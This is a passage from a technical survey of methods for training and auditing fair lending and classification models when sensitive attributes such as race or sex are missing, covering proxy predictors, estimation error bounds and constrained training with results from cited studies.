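In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) use the term "plug-in approach" for fairness corrections that rely on the same labels as the threshold estimate. They prove that parity between the predicted groups does not imply parity between the true groups.

Their first counterexample has two equally large groups and one feature, x, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is also the value to predict. In the first group, 80% of people have x between 0 and 0.5 and 20% between 0.75 and 1. In the second group, 60% have x between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40% between 0.75 and 1. Values are spread evenly within each range. A person is therefore more likely to belong to the first group if x is below 0.5 and to the second if x is above 0.5.

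The most accurate predictions that treat the predicted groups equally are x + 0.3 when x is at most 0.5 and x − 0.2 when x is above 0.5. Both predicted groups then have predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. But 40% of the first true group and 60% of the second have predictions in the lower half of that range. The difference comes from the 20% of the first true group whose predicted group is wrong, all of whom have predictions in the upper half.

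The probabilities behind the labels are exact, so if a prediction in the lower half counted as a positive decision, the weighted estimate would equal the true gap of −0.20, while the threshold estimate would be zero.

The second counterexample uses a rule that is fair when it receives each person's true group, and gives half of each group a prediction above 0.625. When the rule instead receives the group each person more likely belongs to, it gives predictions above 0.625 to 25% of one group and 50% of the other.

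Generali Lince and colleagues also simulated the plug-in correction with two features, one related to the group and one not. They varied the strength of that relationship, γ, from almost 0 to 1. At γ = 0.5, where the best possible classifier assigns about 72% of people to the right group, the plug-in correction could not reach the levels of fairness that other methods did. When they required full parity, true unfairness rose sharply at moderate values of γ. The plug-in correction matched methods that know the true group only as γ approached 1, where the predicted group labels become almost perfect.

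The paper's own method adjusts a trained model's predictions using π instead of the labels. When γ was above 0.1, it removed the group-related signal and kept the unrelated signal. When γ was lower, it pulled everyone's predictions towards the average, which made them fair but inaccurate.

### Multiaccurate proxies

A predictor is multiaccurate for a class of functions if its errors average to zero when weighted by any function in the class. If the class contains every model that training can reach, multiaccuracy is the safety condition for demographic parity.

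*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to fit such predictors. In its setting, one organisation has data on S and fits π, and others use π to train models without seeing S. The first organisation does not know which models the others will choose, so π has to be safe for a whole class of models, such as all linear classifiers.

The version for linear predictors alternates between two programs. The first fits π to S by least squares. The second searches the class for the model on which π has the largest error, and adds a penalty for that error to the first program's loss. This search is an ordinary classification problem in which each person has a weight that depends on π − S. The final π is the average of all the predictors fitted over many rounds.

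If the attribute predictor π misstates each group's rate by at most α for every model in the class, a model that looks fair under π violates the true constraint by at most 2α. Diana and colleagues also show how much data is enough for a predictor that works on the sample to work on new people. This amount grows with the complexity of the model class and as the smallest group shrinks. Halving that group's share can require 32 times as many people.

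Tests of the method used census survey data from New York state, with six prediction tasks and race, sex and age as sensitive attributes. The fairness criterion was equal error rates, which depends on outcomes, as equal opportunity does. The tests compared models trained with the true attribute, with a multiaccurate predictor, with an ordinary linear regression, and with yes/no labels from a logistic regression.

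In predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the results varied by attribute. For age, the multiaccurate predictor worked nearly as well as the true attribute and brought the difference in error rates close to zero, while the linear regression and the yes/no labels could not get below about 0.01. For race, the multiaccurate predictor gave about 0.003 more disparity and 0.01 more error than the true attribute, but clearly beat the yes/no labels. For sex, the yes/no labels reached the lowest disparity of the three substitutes, about 0.0025 on the training data, but with considerably lower accuracy.

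On some of the other tasks, the multiaccurate predictor failed, and models trained with it exceeded the intended fairness limits. Each failure was detectable during fitting. The tests covered only linear predictors and linear classifiers. A neural network can represent many more classifiers, so the condition is harder to meet.

Ordinary linear regression often did almost as well as the special method. One reason may be that least squares already makes the errors average to zero when weighted by any linear function of the features. A lender that fits π by regression on all of its model's inputs therefore gets part of the protection without using the special method.

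Diana and colleagues warn that the guarantee requires π to be fit on data from the same population as the model's training data. If the population changes, a developer who sees only π may not notice that π has stopped working.

### Using only confident predictions

Another approach is to apply the fairness constraint only where the predictor is confident. FairDSR, the method in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probability,

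−π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π),

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 at π = 0.5. To get more reliable probabilities, it keeps a running average of the attribute predictor's weights during training. It then makes several predictions for each person, with random parts of the network switched off, and averages them.

The basic version drops everyone whose group prediction has entropy above a threshold and trains a fair model on the rest, using their predicted groups as labels. The best thresholds were 0.30 on Adult and 0.60 on COMPAS, which keep people whose more likely group has a probability of at least about 0.91 and 0.71, respectively. A second version keeps everyone but gives confident predictions more weight in the fairness constraint. A third trains only on the uncertain people, without the constraint.

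The researchers used a fifth of each dataset to fit the attribute predictor. The table shows their 2023 results for logistic regression, averaged over seven runs.

| Training | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.851 | 0.171 | 0.681 | 0.285 |
| True S | 0.829 | 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.032 |
| Predicted S for everyone | 0.829 | 0.009 | 0.634 | 0.049 |
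| Confident people only | 0.830 | 0.007 | 0.676 | 0.085 |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.846 | 0.032 | 0.672 | 0.027 |
| Uncertain people only | 0.825 | 0.106 | 0.671 | 0.272 |

On Adult, using predicted labels for everyone already worked well, leaving little room for improvement. On COMPAS, dropping people whose predicted attribute was uncertain kept accuracy four points higher but left a larger fairness gap. Weighting people by confidence in the prediction gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap on COMPAS than training with the true attribute. The researchers tuned every method for the lowest unfairness, so the comparison may partly reflect where each method ended up on its trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness.

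The argument for FairDSR is that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to predict. This is true if the attribute predictor makes the best possible use of everything the model sees. With two equal-sized groups, the largest gap is then 2a − 1, where a is the predictor's accuracy. An accuracy of 55% would limit the gap to 0.10. On a law school dataset where the predictor was right 55% of the time, an unconstrained model had a gap of only 0.014.

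The argument fails if the model uses features that the predictor does not. In the two-neighbourhood example, everyone's entropy is 0.50. A threshold of 0.60 would keep all the applicants and leave the gap hidden, and a threshold of 0.30 would keep no one. Dropping people can also make the estimated gap less accurate, as Chen and colleagues found when they applied a stricter cut-off to mortgage data.

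### Deliberately weak predictors

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should choose inaccurate attribute predictors to protect privacy, and then correct for the predictors' errors. The correction resembles an adjusted count, but it needs no auxiliary set because it estimates error rates by comparing the labels that three predictors give to the same people.

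Suppose three predictors have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently given a person's true group. Each person receives zero to three votes for group 1. The shares of people with each number of votes sum to one, so they provide three independent figures, enough to solve for group 1's share, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Two predictors provide only two figures, which is too few. The predictors can be poor, but they have to be better than guessing.

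For COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three programs that infer race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven models with a true gap of about 0.2, the uncorrected threshold estimate was off by 41% to 51% of the true gap. The weighted estimate was worse, at 58% to 67%. One would expect this error from the safety condition, since the predictors used only names and the models used other features. The correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%.

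Those figures come from using one set of error rates for everyone. Using separate rates for each decision was less accurate on COMPAS (errors of 15% to 45%), probably because the three programs' mistakes were not independent within each decision group. On face photographs, the researchers added independent noise to a gender classifier, and separate rates did better than a single set at three of four noise levels. When the labels were 82% accurate, the error was 5% with separate rates, 21% with a single set and 7% with no correction. When they were 58% accurate, the error was 20% with separate rates, 9% with a single set and 78% with no correction.

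Correcting with a single set of rates does not fix the two-neighbourhood failure. If the predictor assigns everyone in A to group 1 and everyone in B to group 0, its overall true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the corrected gap is still zero. Among approved applicants, however, the true positive rate is 30/30 = 1 and the false positive rate is 20/70 = 0.29. Using these rates, the corrected share of group 1 among the approved is (0.5 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.30, which is correct.

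Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the photographs, constraining the corrected gap to be zero. The true gap was between 0.015 and 0.045 and accuracy between 84.7% and 86.0%, depending on which face-recognition network they used to simulate the second and third predictors. With uncorrected labels, the gap was 0.058 and accuracy 84.2%. With true labels, the gap was 0.021 and accuracy 86.5%.

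A developer can increase privacy by flipping some labels at random. If 40% of each group's labels are wrong, seeing a person's label changes the odds on their true group by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

### Groups that stand in for the real ones

A developer with no attribute predictor can use groups already recorded in the data. In *Proxy Fairness* (2018), Gupta, Cotter and colleagues tested whether making a model fairer to such proxy groups also makes it fairer to the groups of interest. They added a separate constant to a trained classifier's scores for each proxy group, choosing the constants so that each group's rate of positive predictions matched its rate of positive outcomes. This criterion differs from demographic parity, but the problem of unknown groups is the same.

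One classifier recommended local businesses, and the groups of interest were small, medium and large firms. The average error in the groups' rates fell from 9.28 to 6.63 percentage points when the proxy was the number of photos users had submitted, and to 0.31 with the true size groups. In a second test, the groups were about 500 content providers, and the proxies were sets of providers of similar size. Using more, smaller sets worked better. The error fell from 16.11 points to 15.90 with two sets, to 13.94 with 100, and to 6.31 with the true providers.

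On Adult, using gender reduced the error across races from 3.73 points to 2.23, almost as much as using race, which reduced it to 2.14. This does not mean that gender reveals race, because the original classifier's overall rate may have been wrong, in which case correcting it for any division of the population would have helped everyone.

Gupta and colleagues also show when the method can do harm. Each set of fairness constraints defines a region of acceptable models. In a simplified setting, if the region for the proxy groups overlaps with the region for the true groups, moving to the nearest model in the proxy region cannot increase the distance to the overlap. If the regions do not overlap, the move can reduce both accuracy and true fairness. A few loose constraints are therefore safer than many strict ones, because they make overlap more likely.

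### Moving a predictor to a new population

Sometimes the only data that include S come from a different population and have different features. A bank might have public mortgage records that include sex but want to train a fraud detector on card transactions. *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing* (Islam, Chen and Cai, 2024) trains two networks to convert both datasets into a common representation. It pairs people with the same kind of outcome, such as an approved loan and a legitimate transaction, and makes the paired representations as correlated as possible. A predictor then learns to predict S from the representation of the dataset that includes S.

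The predictor then adapts to the new population by labeling everyone in it and training on the more confident half of the labels as if they were true. For the other half, it learns to give the same answer when a little noise is added to the representation. A relaxed version instead uses the true sensitive attribute S for 1% of the new population.

In the main tests, the sensitive attribute was gender. With no labels from the new population, the method cut the gap on Adult from 0.164 to 0.078 but reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks people by outcome, from 0.910 to 0.828. With 1% of labels, the gap was 0.103 and the AUC 0.900. On a newer census dataset, the gap fell from 0.123 to 0.096 without labels and to 0.083 with labels. When the method used Adult to predict race in COMPAS, whose population has little in common with Adult's, the gap fell only from 0.235 to 0.221.

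Some methods compute a fairness measure from the estimated groups and add it to training as a penalty or constraint. Islam and colleagues report that these methods struggled to remove bias in their setting, which they attribute to noise in the group estimates. They instead train a second network to guess the estimated group from the model's prediction, and penalise the model when the guess is right. This avoids computing the fairness measure, but the second network still learns from the estimated groups, so it can learn their errors too.

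### Does a more accurate predictor help?

Researchers disagree about whether more accurate group labels improve the estimate of the fairness gap, partly because they make different assumptions. Zhu and colleagues show that if the labels are unrelated to the model's decisions among people in the same true group, the error in the uncorrected estimate is at most the true gap times the sum of two error rates: the share of people labelled group 1 who belong to group 0, and the share labelled group 0 who belong to group 1. Under that assumption, more accurate labels directly improve the estimate. The plug-in simulation also suggests that accuracy helps, since the correction worked only with nearly perfect labels.

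Diana and colleagues, however, argue that a predictor can be multiaccurate even when S is hard to predict. In the extreme case where the features contain no information about S, π equals p for everyone. This predictor is useless for labelling individuals, but the estimated gap of zero is correct for any model that uses only those features. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* also cites a 2021 finding by Awasthi and colleagues that the most accurate attribute predictor does not necessarily give the most accurate measurement of bias.

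High accuracy can also be misleading when one group is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of applicants and a predictor labels 95% of each group correctly. About 32% of the people it labels as group 1 then belong to group 0. Even if the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the threshold estimate is only about two-thirds of the true gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds a similar effect in audits that use inferred race in a regression, where estimated disparities shrink towards the majority group even when overall accuracy is high.

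If the attribute predictor's mistakes are related to the decisions, higher accuracy reduces the gap that can go undetected but doesn't eliminate it. In the two-neighbourhood example, the true gap can be as large as 0.40 when the estimated gap is zero, which is twice the error rate of the neighbourhood labels. With 95% accuracy, the true gap can still be 0.10.

When a lender fits its own predictor, using all of the model's inputs in π therefore matters more than labeling individuals accurately. Accuracy matters more when a lender relies on an outside proxy such as BISG, because the lender cannot check how the proxy's errors relate to its model's decisions.

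## Constraints that allow for estimation error

With a penalty, the lender chooses how heavily to weight unfairness and finds out after training how large the gap is. A lender that needs the gap to stay within a limit α can instead minimise the average prediction loss subject to |Δ| ≤ α.

If the lender can only estimate Δ, however, a model may meet the limit according to the estimate but actually exceed it. Several research groups therefore build the possible error into the constraint. Their methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the error, and a method that assumes less has to leave a larger margin.

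### Multipliers that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose weight changes during training. The loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + μ(|Δ| − α)

The multiplier μ starts at zero and cannot be negative. Training alternates between two updates.

1. With μ fixed, the model takes one or more gradient steps to lower the loss.
2. With the model fixed, μ changes to max(0, μ + η(|Δ| − α)), where η is a step size.

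The multiplier μ rises while the gap is above the limit and falls once it is below. Suppose the limit in the four-type example is 0.10, η is 1, and the lender trains the model fully between updates. The gap starts at 0.24, which is 0.14 above the limit, so μ becomes 0.14. The retrained model has a gap of 0.21, μ rises to 0.25, and the next gap is 0.18. μ settles at about 0.5, where the scores are roughly 0.39, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.67 and the gap is 0.10. An absolute penalty with λ = 0.5 would give the same model, but the lender would have to find that value by trial and error. If the model meets the limit without a penalty, μ stays at zero.

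FairGrad's multipliers work similarly, with a limit of zero. Batch noise cancels in FairGrad, and the lender can get the same effect by replacing |Δ| ≤ α with two constraints on the signed gap, Δ ≤ α and −Δ ≤ α, each with its own multiplier.

### How wide the worst case is

A cautious lender might require that the gap stay below the limit whatever errors its group data contain. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to compute the range of gaps such a lender would have to consider. The lender has one dataset with decisions and outcomes but no S, and another with S but no outcomes. Both contain the same proxies, such as surname and address. The computed range is the smallest that includes every gap consistent with the two datasets, so its width measures how uncertain the gap remains given the data.

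The two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each, and group 1 makes up 80% of A and 20% of B. If a lender approves 50 people in each, group 1 receives between 30 and 50 of the approvals in A, because only 20 people there belong to group 0. In B, group 1 receives between 0 and 20. Its total is therefore between 30 and 70, and the gap in approval rates between the groups is anywhere from −0.40 to +0.40.

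If the lender trains its model to keep this whole range within ±0.10, it must either approve at most 5% of all applicants or refuse at most 5%. At any other approval rate, the approvals could be divided between the groups unevenly enough to exceed the limit. Even a lottery that approved half of the applicants at random, and so favoured nobody, would fail the test.

More applicants would not narrow the range, because it does not come from sampling error. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) used race probabilities based on names and addresses to compute these bounds for models that predict whether people voted in the 2016 US election. In Florida, they found a true gap of −0.16 between Black and other voters, while the bounds were −0.55 and +0.28, each with a sampling error of only about 0.01.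 The bounds included zero in all six states studied, so they did not show which group the model favoured.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, derive worst-case bounds for equalised odds. This criterion requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Their lender has yes/no group labels from an attribute predictor and knows how often the labels are wrong. Suppose a share U of all applicants belongs to group 1 but has the label 0, and an equal share belongs to group 0 but has the label 1. If r₁ and r₀ are the shares of all applicants who would repay and have each label, the largest possible difference in approval rates among repayers is

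|difference between the labelled groups| + U(1/r₁ + 1/r₀)

If r₁ = r₀ = 0.3 and the labels are 96% accurate, U is 0.02 and the second term is 0.13. The model cannot reduce this term, so the lender could not guarantee a limit of 0.10 even if the labelled groups had identical approval rates. With 90% accuracy, the term is 0.33. The term is so large because it allows for the worst case, in which every mislabelled person would repay and the lender approved all the mislabelled members of one group and refused all those of the other.

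The bounds require enough approved and refused people in each labelled group for this worst case to be possible. In the example with 96% accuracy, the approval rates must be between 7% and 93%. Bharti and colleagues point out that a developer can check this condition without having both S and outcomes for the same people, unlike the independence assumptions in earlier work.

Equal approval rates across the labelled groups guarantee the smallest worst-case difference between the true groups only if the two kinds of labelling error are equally common. Suppose 6% of all applicants are group 1 members labelled 0, and 2% are group 0 members labelled 1. If the lender approves 75% of repayers in both labelled groups, the true difference could be as large as 0.34. Approving 80% of repayers labelled 1 and 73% of those labelled 0 reduces the worst case to 0.27, the lowest possible in this example.

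These methods reach the best rates by changing some of a trained model's decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's predicted group. If a US lender used a proxy for race this way, it would be disparate treatment.

### Training against the worst case

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, train models under worst-case constraints. They first bound the unfairness that can result if a developer ignores errors in the group labels. If the labels are wrong for at most a share γ of a true group, and the labelled group is the same size as the true one, a model that meets a fairness limit for the labelled group can exceed that limit by at most γ for the true group.

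The first method, distributionally robust optimisation, removes this excess. It requires the model to be fair for every group the lender could form by replacing a share γ of the labelled group with other people. If the approval rate in the labelled group is 50% and γ is 0.2, the true rate could be anything from 30% to 70%, and the constraint must hold across this range.

Soft group assignment, the second method, uses the bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou. It gives each person a weight for each group, based on the person's label, decision and outcome. The weights must match the known error rates. For instance, group 1 can make up anywhere from 60% to 100% of the approved applicants in neighbourhood A, as long as it makes up 80% of all applicants there. At each step, the program finds the weights that make the model look least fair, then updates the model using those weights.

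The second method is less conservative because it accounts for where the mislabelled people are. Suppose the lender approves 50 people in A but only 10 in B. The 20 members of group 1 who live in B can have received at most 10 approvals, so soft assignment gives an upper bound of 60% on group 1's approval rate, while the first method still allows for 70%.

Wang and colleagues prove that an ideal version of soft assignment converges to a near-optimal model that meets the constraints on average. But this version must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and it produces a mixture of models. The practical version takes a single gradient step instead of solving that problem, and has no such guarantee.

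They tested both methods on the Adult data with three racial groups and on the CreditCard data with three levels of education. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels with random wrong ones. Both robust methods met the constraints on average at every noise level, while the violations of a model trained as if the labels were correct grew with the noise. The robust models made more errors, especially under the first method, and the difference grew with the noise. With true labels, the fairness constraints barely raised the error rate on these data. On Adult, it was 14.6% with the constraint and 14.5% without it, so the robust models lost accuracy almost entirely because the true groups were unknown.

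### Narrower bounds from a few true labels

Elzayn and colleagues narrow the range by using true labels for a small part of the main data. Their lender also has a probability π for everyone, for instance from BISG. They combine the weighted estimate, which they call the probabilistic estimator, with a linear estimator, the slope from a regression of the decisions on π:

Δ_L = Cov(Ŷ, π) / Var(π)

The weighted and linear estimates have the same numerator, but the weighted estimate divides it by p(1 − p), the variance of S, while the linear estimate divides it by Var(π). Var(π) is smaller than p(1 − p) unless π identifies everyone's group with certainty, so the linear estimate has the same sign and is further from zero. In the four-type example, Var(π) is 0.075 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a weighted estimate of −0.24 corresponds to a linear estimate of −0.80.

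If π is calibrated, the weighted estimate's error in large samples has the form that Chen and colleagues found, and the linear estimate has a similar one:

Δ_W = Δ − E[Cov(Ŷ, S | π)] / Var(S)

Δ_L = Δ + E[Cov(Ŷ, π | S)] / Var(π)

The first covariance shows whether the lender favours one group among applicants with the same π. The second shows whether the lender favours applicants with a high or low π within each group. The second covariance appears because the regression attributes every difference between high-π and low-π applicants to group membership, including differences within a group.

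When both covariances are negative, the linear estimate is below the true gap and the weighted estimate is above it. When both are positive, the order is reversed. Both are negative if, for example, a lender approves Black applicants less often than their white neighbours and also approves applicants of either race less often in mostly Black areas. Chen and colleagues found the first of these patterns in their mortgage data. In the four-type example with a 10-point disadvantage for group 1 within each type, the true gap of −0.31 lies between the estimates of −0.80 and −0.24.

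For the late model in the two-neighbourhood example, the two covariances have different signs, and both estimates are zero even though the true gap is −0.40. The first covariance is −0.10 because the lender favours group 0 within each neighbourhood. The second is +0.036 because, within each group, the lender approves more people in A, where π is higher. A lender with some true labels from both neighbourhoods could calculate these covariances and see that it cannot trust the estimates.

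The formulas also assume that π is right on average at each of its values. If it is not, the lender can regress S on π among the labelled people and use the fitted values instead. This corrects the linear estimate but adds a covariance term to the error of the weighted estimate. The name-based probabilities in the voter data tended to be too high for Black voters, and Elzayn and colleagues used them without this correction.

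The test of the bounds used 150,000 voters per state, with race revealed for 1,500 of them. In Florida, the weighted estimate was −0.12 and the linear estimate was −0.27, on either side of the true gap of −0.16. Across states and fairness criteria, the new range was on average 3.8 times narrower than the worst-case range, and up to 5.5 times narrower. It was still not very precise, since the Florida estimates each had a margin of error of 0.13, which widens the range to between −0.40 and +0.01. In South Carolina, the estimates were −0.03 and −0.08 and the true gap was −0.10, so the range included the true gap only because of the margin of error.

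### Adding the conditions to training

A lender that audits a finished model can only check whether the two covariances have the same sign. During training, it can require them to. Elzayn and colleagues solve two problems. In the first, the model minimises prediction loss subject to

Δ_L ≤ α, E[Cov(Ŷ, S | π)] ≥ 0 and E[Cov(Ŷ, π | S)] ≥ 0

In the second, all the signs are reversed, so Δ_L is at least −α and neither covariance is positive. The lender keeps whichever of the two models has the lower loss. The program calculates Δ_L on all the training data and the covariances on the labelled part only.

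Both covariance conditions are necessary. The condition on Cov(Ŷ, π | S) ensures that the true gap is at most Δ_L, but by itself it would allow a gap of −0.50. The other condition ensures that the gap is at least Δ_W. Together, the conditions mean that Δ_W is no higher than Δ_L. Since Δ_W has the same sign as Δ_L and is closer to zero, neither can be negative, so the true gap lies between 0 and α.

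These conditions exclude the late model in the two-neighbourhood example. They also exclude some fair models, so the method finds the best model whose fairness it can guarantee, which may not be the best fair model.

The limit on Δ_L also includes a margin. In Florida, the linear estimate was about 2.25 times the weighted one, so a limit of 0.04 on the linear estimate keeps the weighted estimate below 0.02. With a less informative π, as in the four-type example, the ratio is 3.3.

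Training uses the Lagrangian method with three multipliers, one for each condition. In the first problem, the multiplier for a covariance should rise while that covariance is negative. The paper's pseudocode raises it when the covariance is positive. This contradicts the paper's loss function, so implementations should reverse that sign.

The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of models produced during training. If the lender picks one of them at random, the expected values of Δ_L and the covariances meet their limits, apart from an error that shrinks with more data and more training rounds. The expected loss is also close to the best possible under these constraints. Individual models in the sequence may still be unfair. If half of them had a gap of 0.20 and the other half had none, the average would meet a limit of 0.10. A lender could achieve the average gap by drawing a new model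 for each applicant, but identical applicants might then receive different decisions.

In their experiments, Elzayn and colleagues instead used a single model, the one with the lowest training loss among those that met all the conditions on the training data. The guarantee does not cover this choice. The lender may select a model that meets the covariance conditions by chance, particularly when labels are few. By a rough calculation, with 1,500 labelled Florida voters, about 210 of them Black, uncertainty in the first covariance could shift the gap by 0.05 in either direction.

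### Results on voter records

The main training experiment used 150,000 Florida voter records, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. True race was available for 1,500 people, or 1% of the total. Logistic regression models predicted turnout from age, gender, income, education and home values. The researchers set limits of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 on the gap in positive predictions, in false positive rates and in true positive rates. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times and counted a limit as met if the average gap on the test data was below it.

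They compared their method with soft group assignment and with two methods that impose the fairness constraint only on people whose race is known. One trains the model only on those people. The other, an extension that Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) proposed in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, computes the prediction loss on everyone.

| Method | Limits met |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate with covariance conditions | 12 of 12 |
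| Soft group assignment | 1 of 8 |
| Fairness on labelled people, loss on everyone | 0 of 12 |
| Labelled people only | 0 of 12 |

Soft group assignment has only eight combinations because its code does not cover demographic parity.

The two methods that rely on labelled people failed because 1,500 records are too few to measure such small gaps. With about 210 Black voters, the measured gap has a standard error of almost 0.04, as large as the strictest limit. A model can therefore meet the limit on the labelled people but exceed it on everyone else. The test may also have been slightly unfair to the extension, because its guarantee includes an unknown term that Elzayn and colleagues had to set to zero.

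Soft assignment's failure is more surprising, since the method guards against the worst case. The researchers used the practical version of the algorithm, which has no guarantee, and chose its settings by checking fairness on the labelled part of a validation set, about 360 people. The result is stronger evidence about this version than about worst-case constraints in general.

The accuracy results were more mixed. Turnout is hard to predict, and an unconstrained model was right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for predicting that everyone votes. When the constraint was on true positive rates, the new method was more accurate than soft assignment and the extension, even though it reduced the gap much further. When the constraint was on demographic parity, training on the labelled people alone gave higher accuracy at moderate gaps, but it never met its set limit. The new method's accuracy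 was usually within two percentage points of that of a model trained on everyone's true race. It fell further behind at the strictest limits, mostly because its safety margin pushed the gap lower than necessary.

On COMPAS, with 6,128 defendants and about 613 labels, the method met 34 of 36 limits. The extension met only three but had the highest accuracy for demographic parity and false positive rates.

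The researchers also used simulated data to find out when a lender can do without the method. With 10 features and 50,000 records, training on the labelled part worked if that part was large enough. With 50 features, training this way missed the target even with 10,000 labels. The researchers designed these simulations so that the covariance conditions would tend to hold, which favours their method. They caution that if the labelled part is extremely small, a model may meet these conditions there but not in the full data.

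### Constraints with known error rates

A lender can avoid large margins if it knows how the errors arise. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that each person's label is wrong with a known probability that depends only on the person's true group. Let η₀ be this probability for members of group 0 and η₁ for members of group 1. The share of all applicants who are approved members of group 1 is then

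[(1 − η₀) · P(approved, label 1) − η₀ · P(approved, label 0)] / (1 − η₀ − η₁)

This is the adjusted count in a different form, with tpr = 1 − η₁ and fpr = η₀. The program calculates the corresponding rate for each group and requires the lower rate to be at least τ times the higher. With τ = 0.8, this is the four-fifths rule. With more than two groups, a matrix of error probabilities replaces η₀ and η₁.

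The constraint does not account for errors that depend on the decision, so the late model in the two-neighbourhood example would satisfy it. The method is therefore better suited to labels scrambled at random to protect privacy than to labels inferred from an address.

Under its assumption, the method has a stronger guarantee than the Lagrangian approach, because it applies to a single model instead of an average. With high probability, the loss is no higher than that of the best fair model, and the ratio between the groups' rates falls only slightly below τ, if at all. But for a linear model with ten features, error rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula for this probability gives a useful result only with tens of billions of people. If the lender has to estimate the error rates, mistakes in those estimates weaken the guarantee further, in proportion to their size.

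The experiments are more informative for datasets of ordinary size. Celis and colleagues mislabelled 30% of one group and 10% of the other and gave the program these rates. The table shows the results when sex is the sensitive attribute. It lists accuracy first, then the ratio of the lower to the higher rate of positive decisions.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
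| Constraint on the noisy labels | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| Denoised constraint, τ = 0.7 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| Denoised constraint, τ = 0.9 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.86 |

On Adult, correcting for the errors brought the groups closer together without reducing accuracy, but the results varied widely between runs, with a reported standard error of 0.15 for the 0.85 ratio. Soft group assignment reached a ratio of 0.73 with an accuracy of 0.70 on the same data, although it was designed to equalise false positive rates. According to the paper's description, the researchers also used noisy labels to measure fairness on the test data. Random label errors mix the two groups, so the true ratios are probably lower than those in the table.

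### Allowing only for sampling error

If the lender has correct labels for a random sample of people, its only uncertainty about the gap comes from the size of the sample. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (Shah, Shen and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this with an algorithm called Bootstrap-S, which creates several slightly different versions of the labelled set by drawing people from it at random, with replacement. The model has to meet the fairness limit on the original set and on every resampled version, and each of these constraints has its own multiplier.

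If the limit is 0.10 and the measured gap varies by about 0.05 between resampled sets, a model with a gap of 0.09 on the original set would probably exceed the limit on at least one of the others, so training has to reduce the gap further. This margin below the limit shrinks automatically as the labelled set grows, because the measurements become more consistent. Drawing more sets makes the constraint stricter but takes more computation.

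The idea comes from a simplified problem in which all variables follow a normal distribution. Shah and colleagues place a region of uncertainty around the estimated correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute, and require fairness for every correlation in the region. They show that enforcing fairness at three well-chosen points is enough to guarantee this. In some cases the extra protection does not reduce accuracy, because the best fair model already meets the limit for the whole region. In 1,000 simulated trials, models trained this way never exceeded the limit. Bootstrap-S came close to this without assuming a normal distribution, and did better with more resampled sets.

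They then trained small neural networks on the Adult data with only 100 recorded values of sex and five resampled sets. A model with a single constraint on the 100 people stayed above a certain level of unfairness, however strict the limit. Bootstrap-S usually reached levels similar to those of a model trained with everyone's sex recorded, and it kept relatively high accuracy. These results show the range of fairness the method can reach. Counting how often a method meets a given limit, as Elzayn and colleagues did, is a stronger test.

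The real-data experiments on missing attributes removed values completely at random. In a voluntary survey, resampling the respondents cannot show how they differ from the people who declined to answer.

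## Training with no attribute data at all

Some lenders have no survey, partial labels or outside proxy such as BISG. Their files contain past borrowers' features and outcomes, but nothing that links anyone to a group. These lenders can still calculate their approval rate, each person's loss and the average loss of any set of people they can define. They cannot calculate the gap between groups, because the same decisions would produce different gaps depending on who belongs to which group.

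### One model, two groupings

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and the lender records neither sex nor race. Its model makes these approvals:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Men | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Total | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

The model satisfies demographic parity for sex because it approves half of the women and half of the men, but its approval rates differ by 60 points between races. A second model could approve 20 of 25 men and 5 of 25 women of each race, which would equalize approval rates by race but create a 60-point gap by sex. Both models approve 50 people, and the lender's files don't show which groups either model disadvantages.

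Any model that approves some people and refuses others is unfair under at least one possible grouping, the one that separates the people it approves from those it refuses. Only a model that gives everyone the same decision is fair under every grouping, so a useful method has to assume something about which groups matter.

Requiring equal errors across every possible grouping is less drastic than requiring equal approval rates. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model works equally well for the groups in every possible grouping if and only if its loss is about the same for every individual. A model that predicts everyone's outcome perfectly meets this condition, though it may violate demographic parity.

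### Protecting every group above a minimum size

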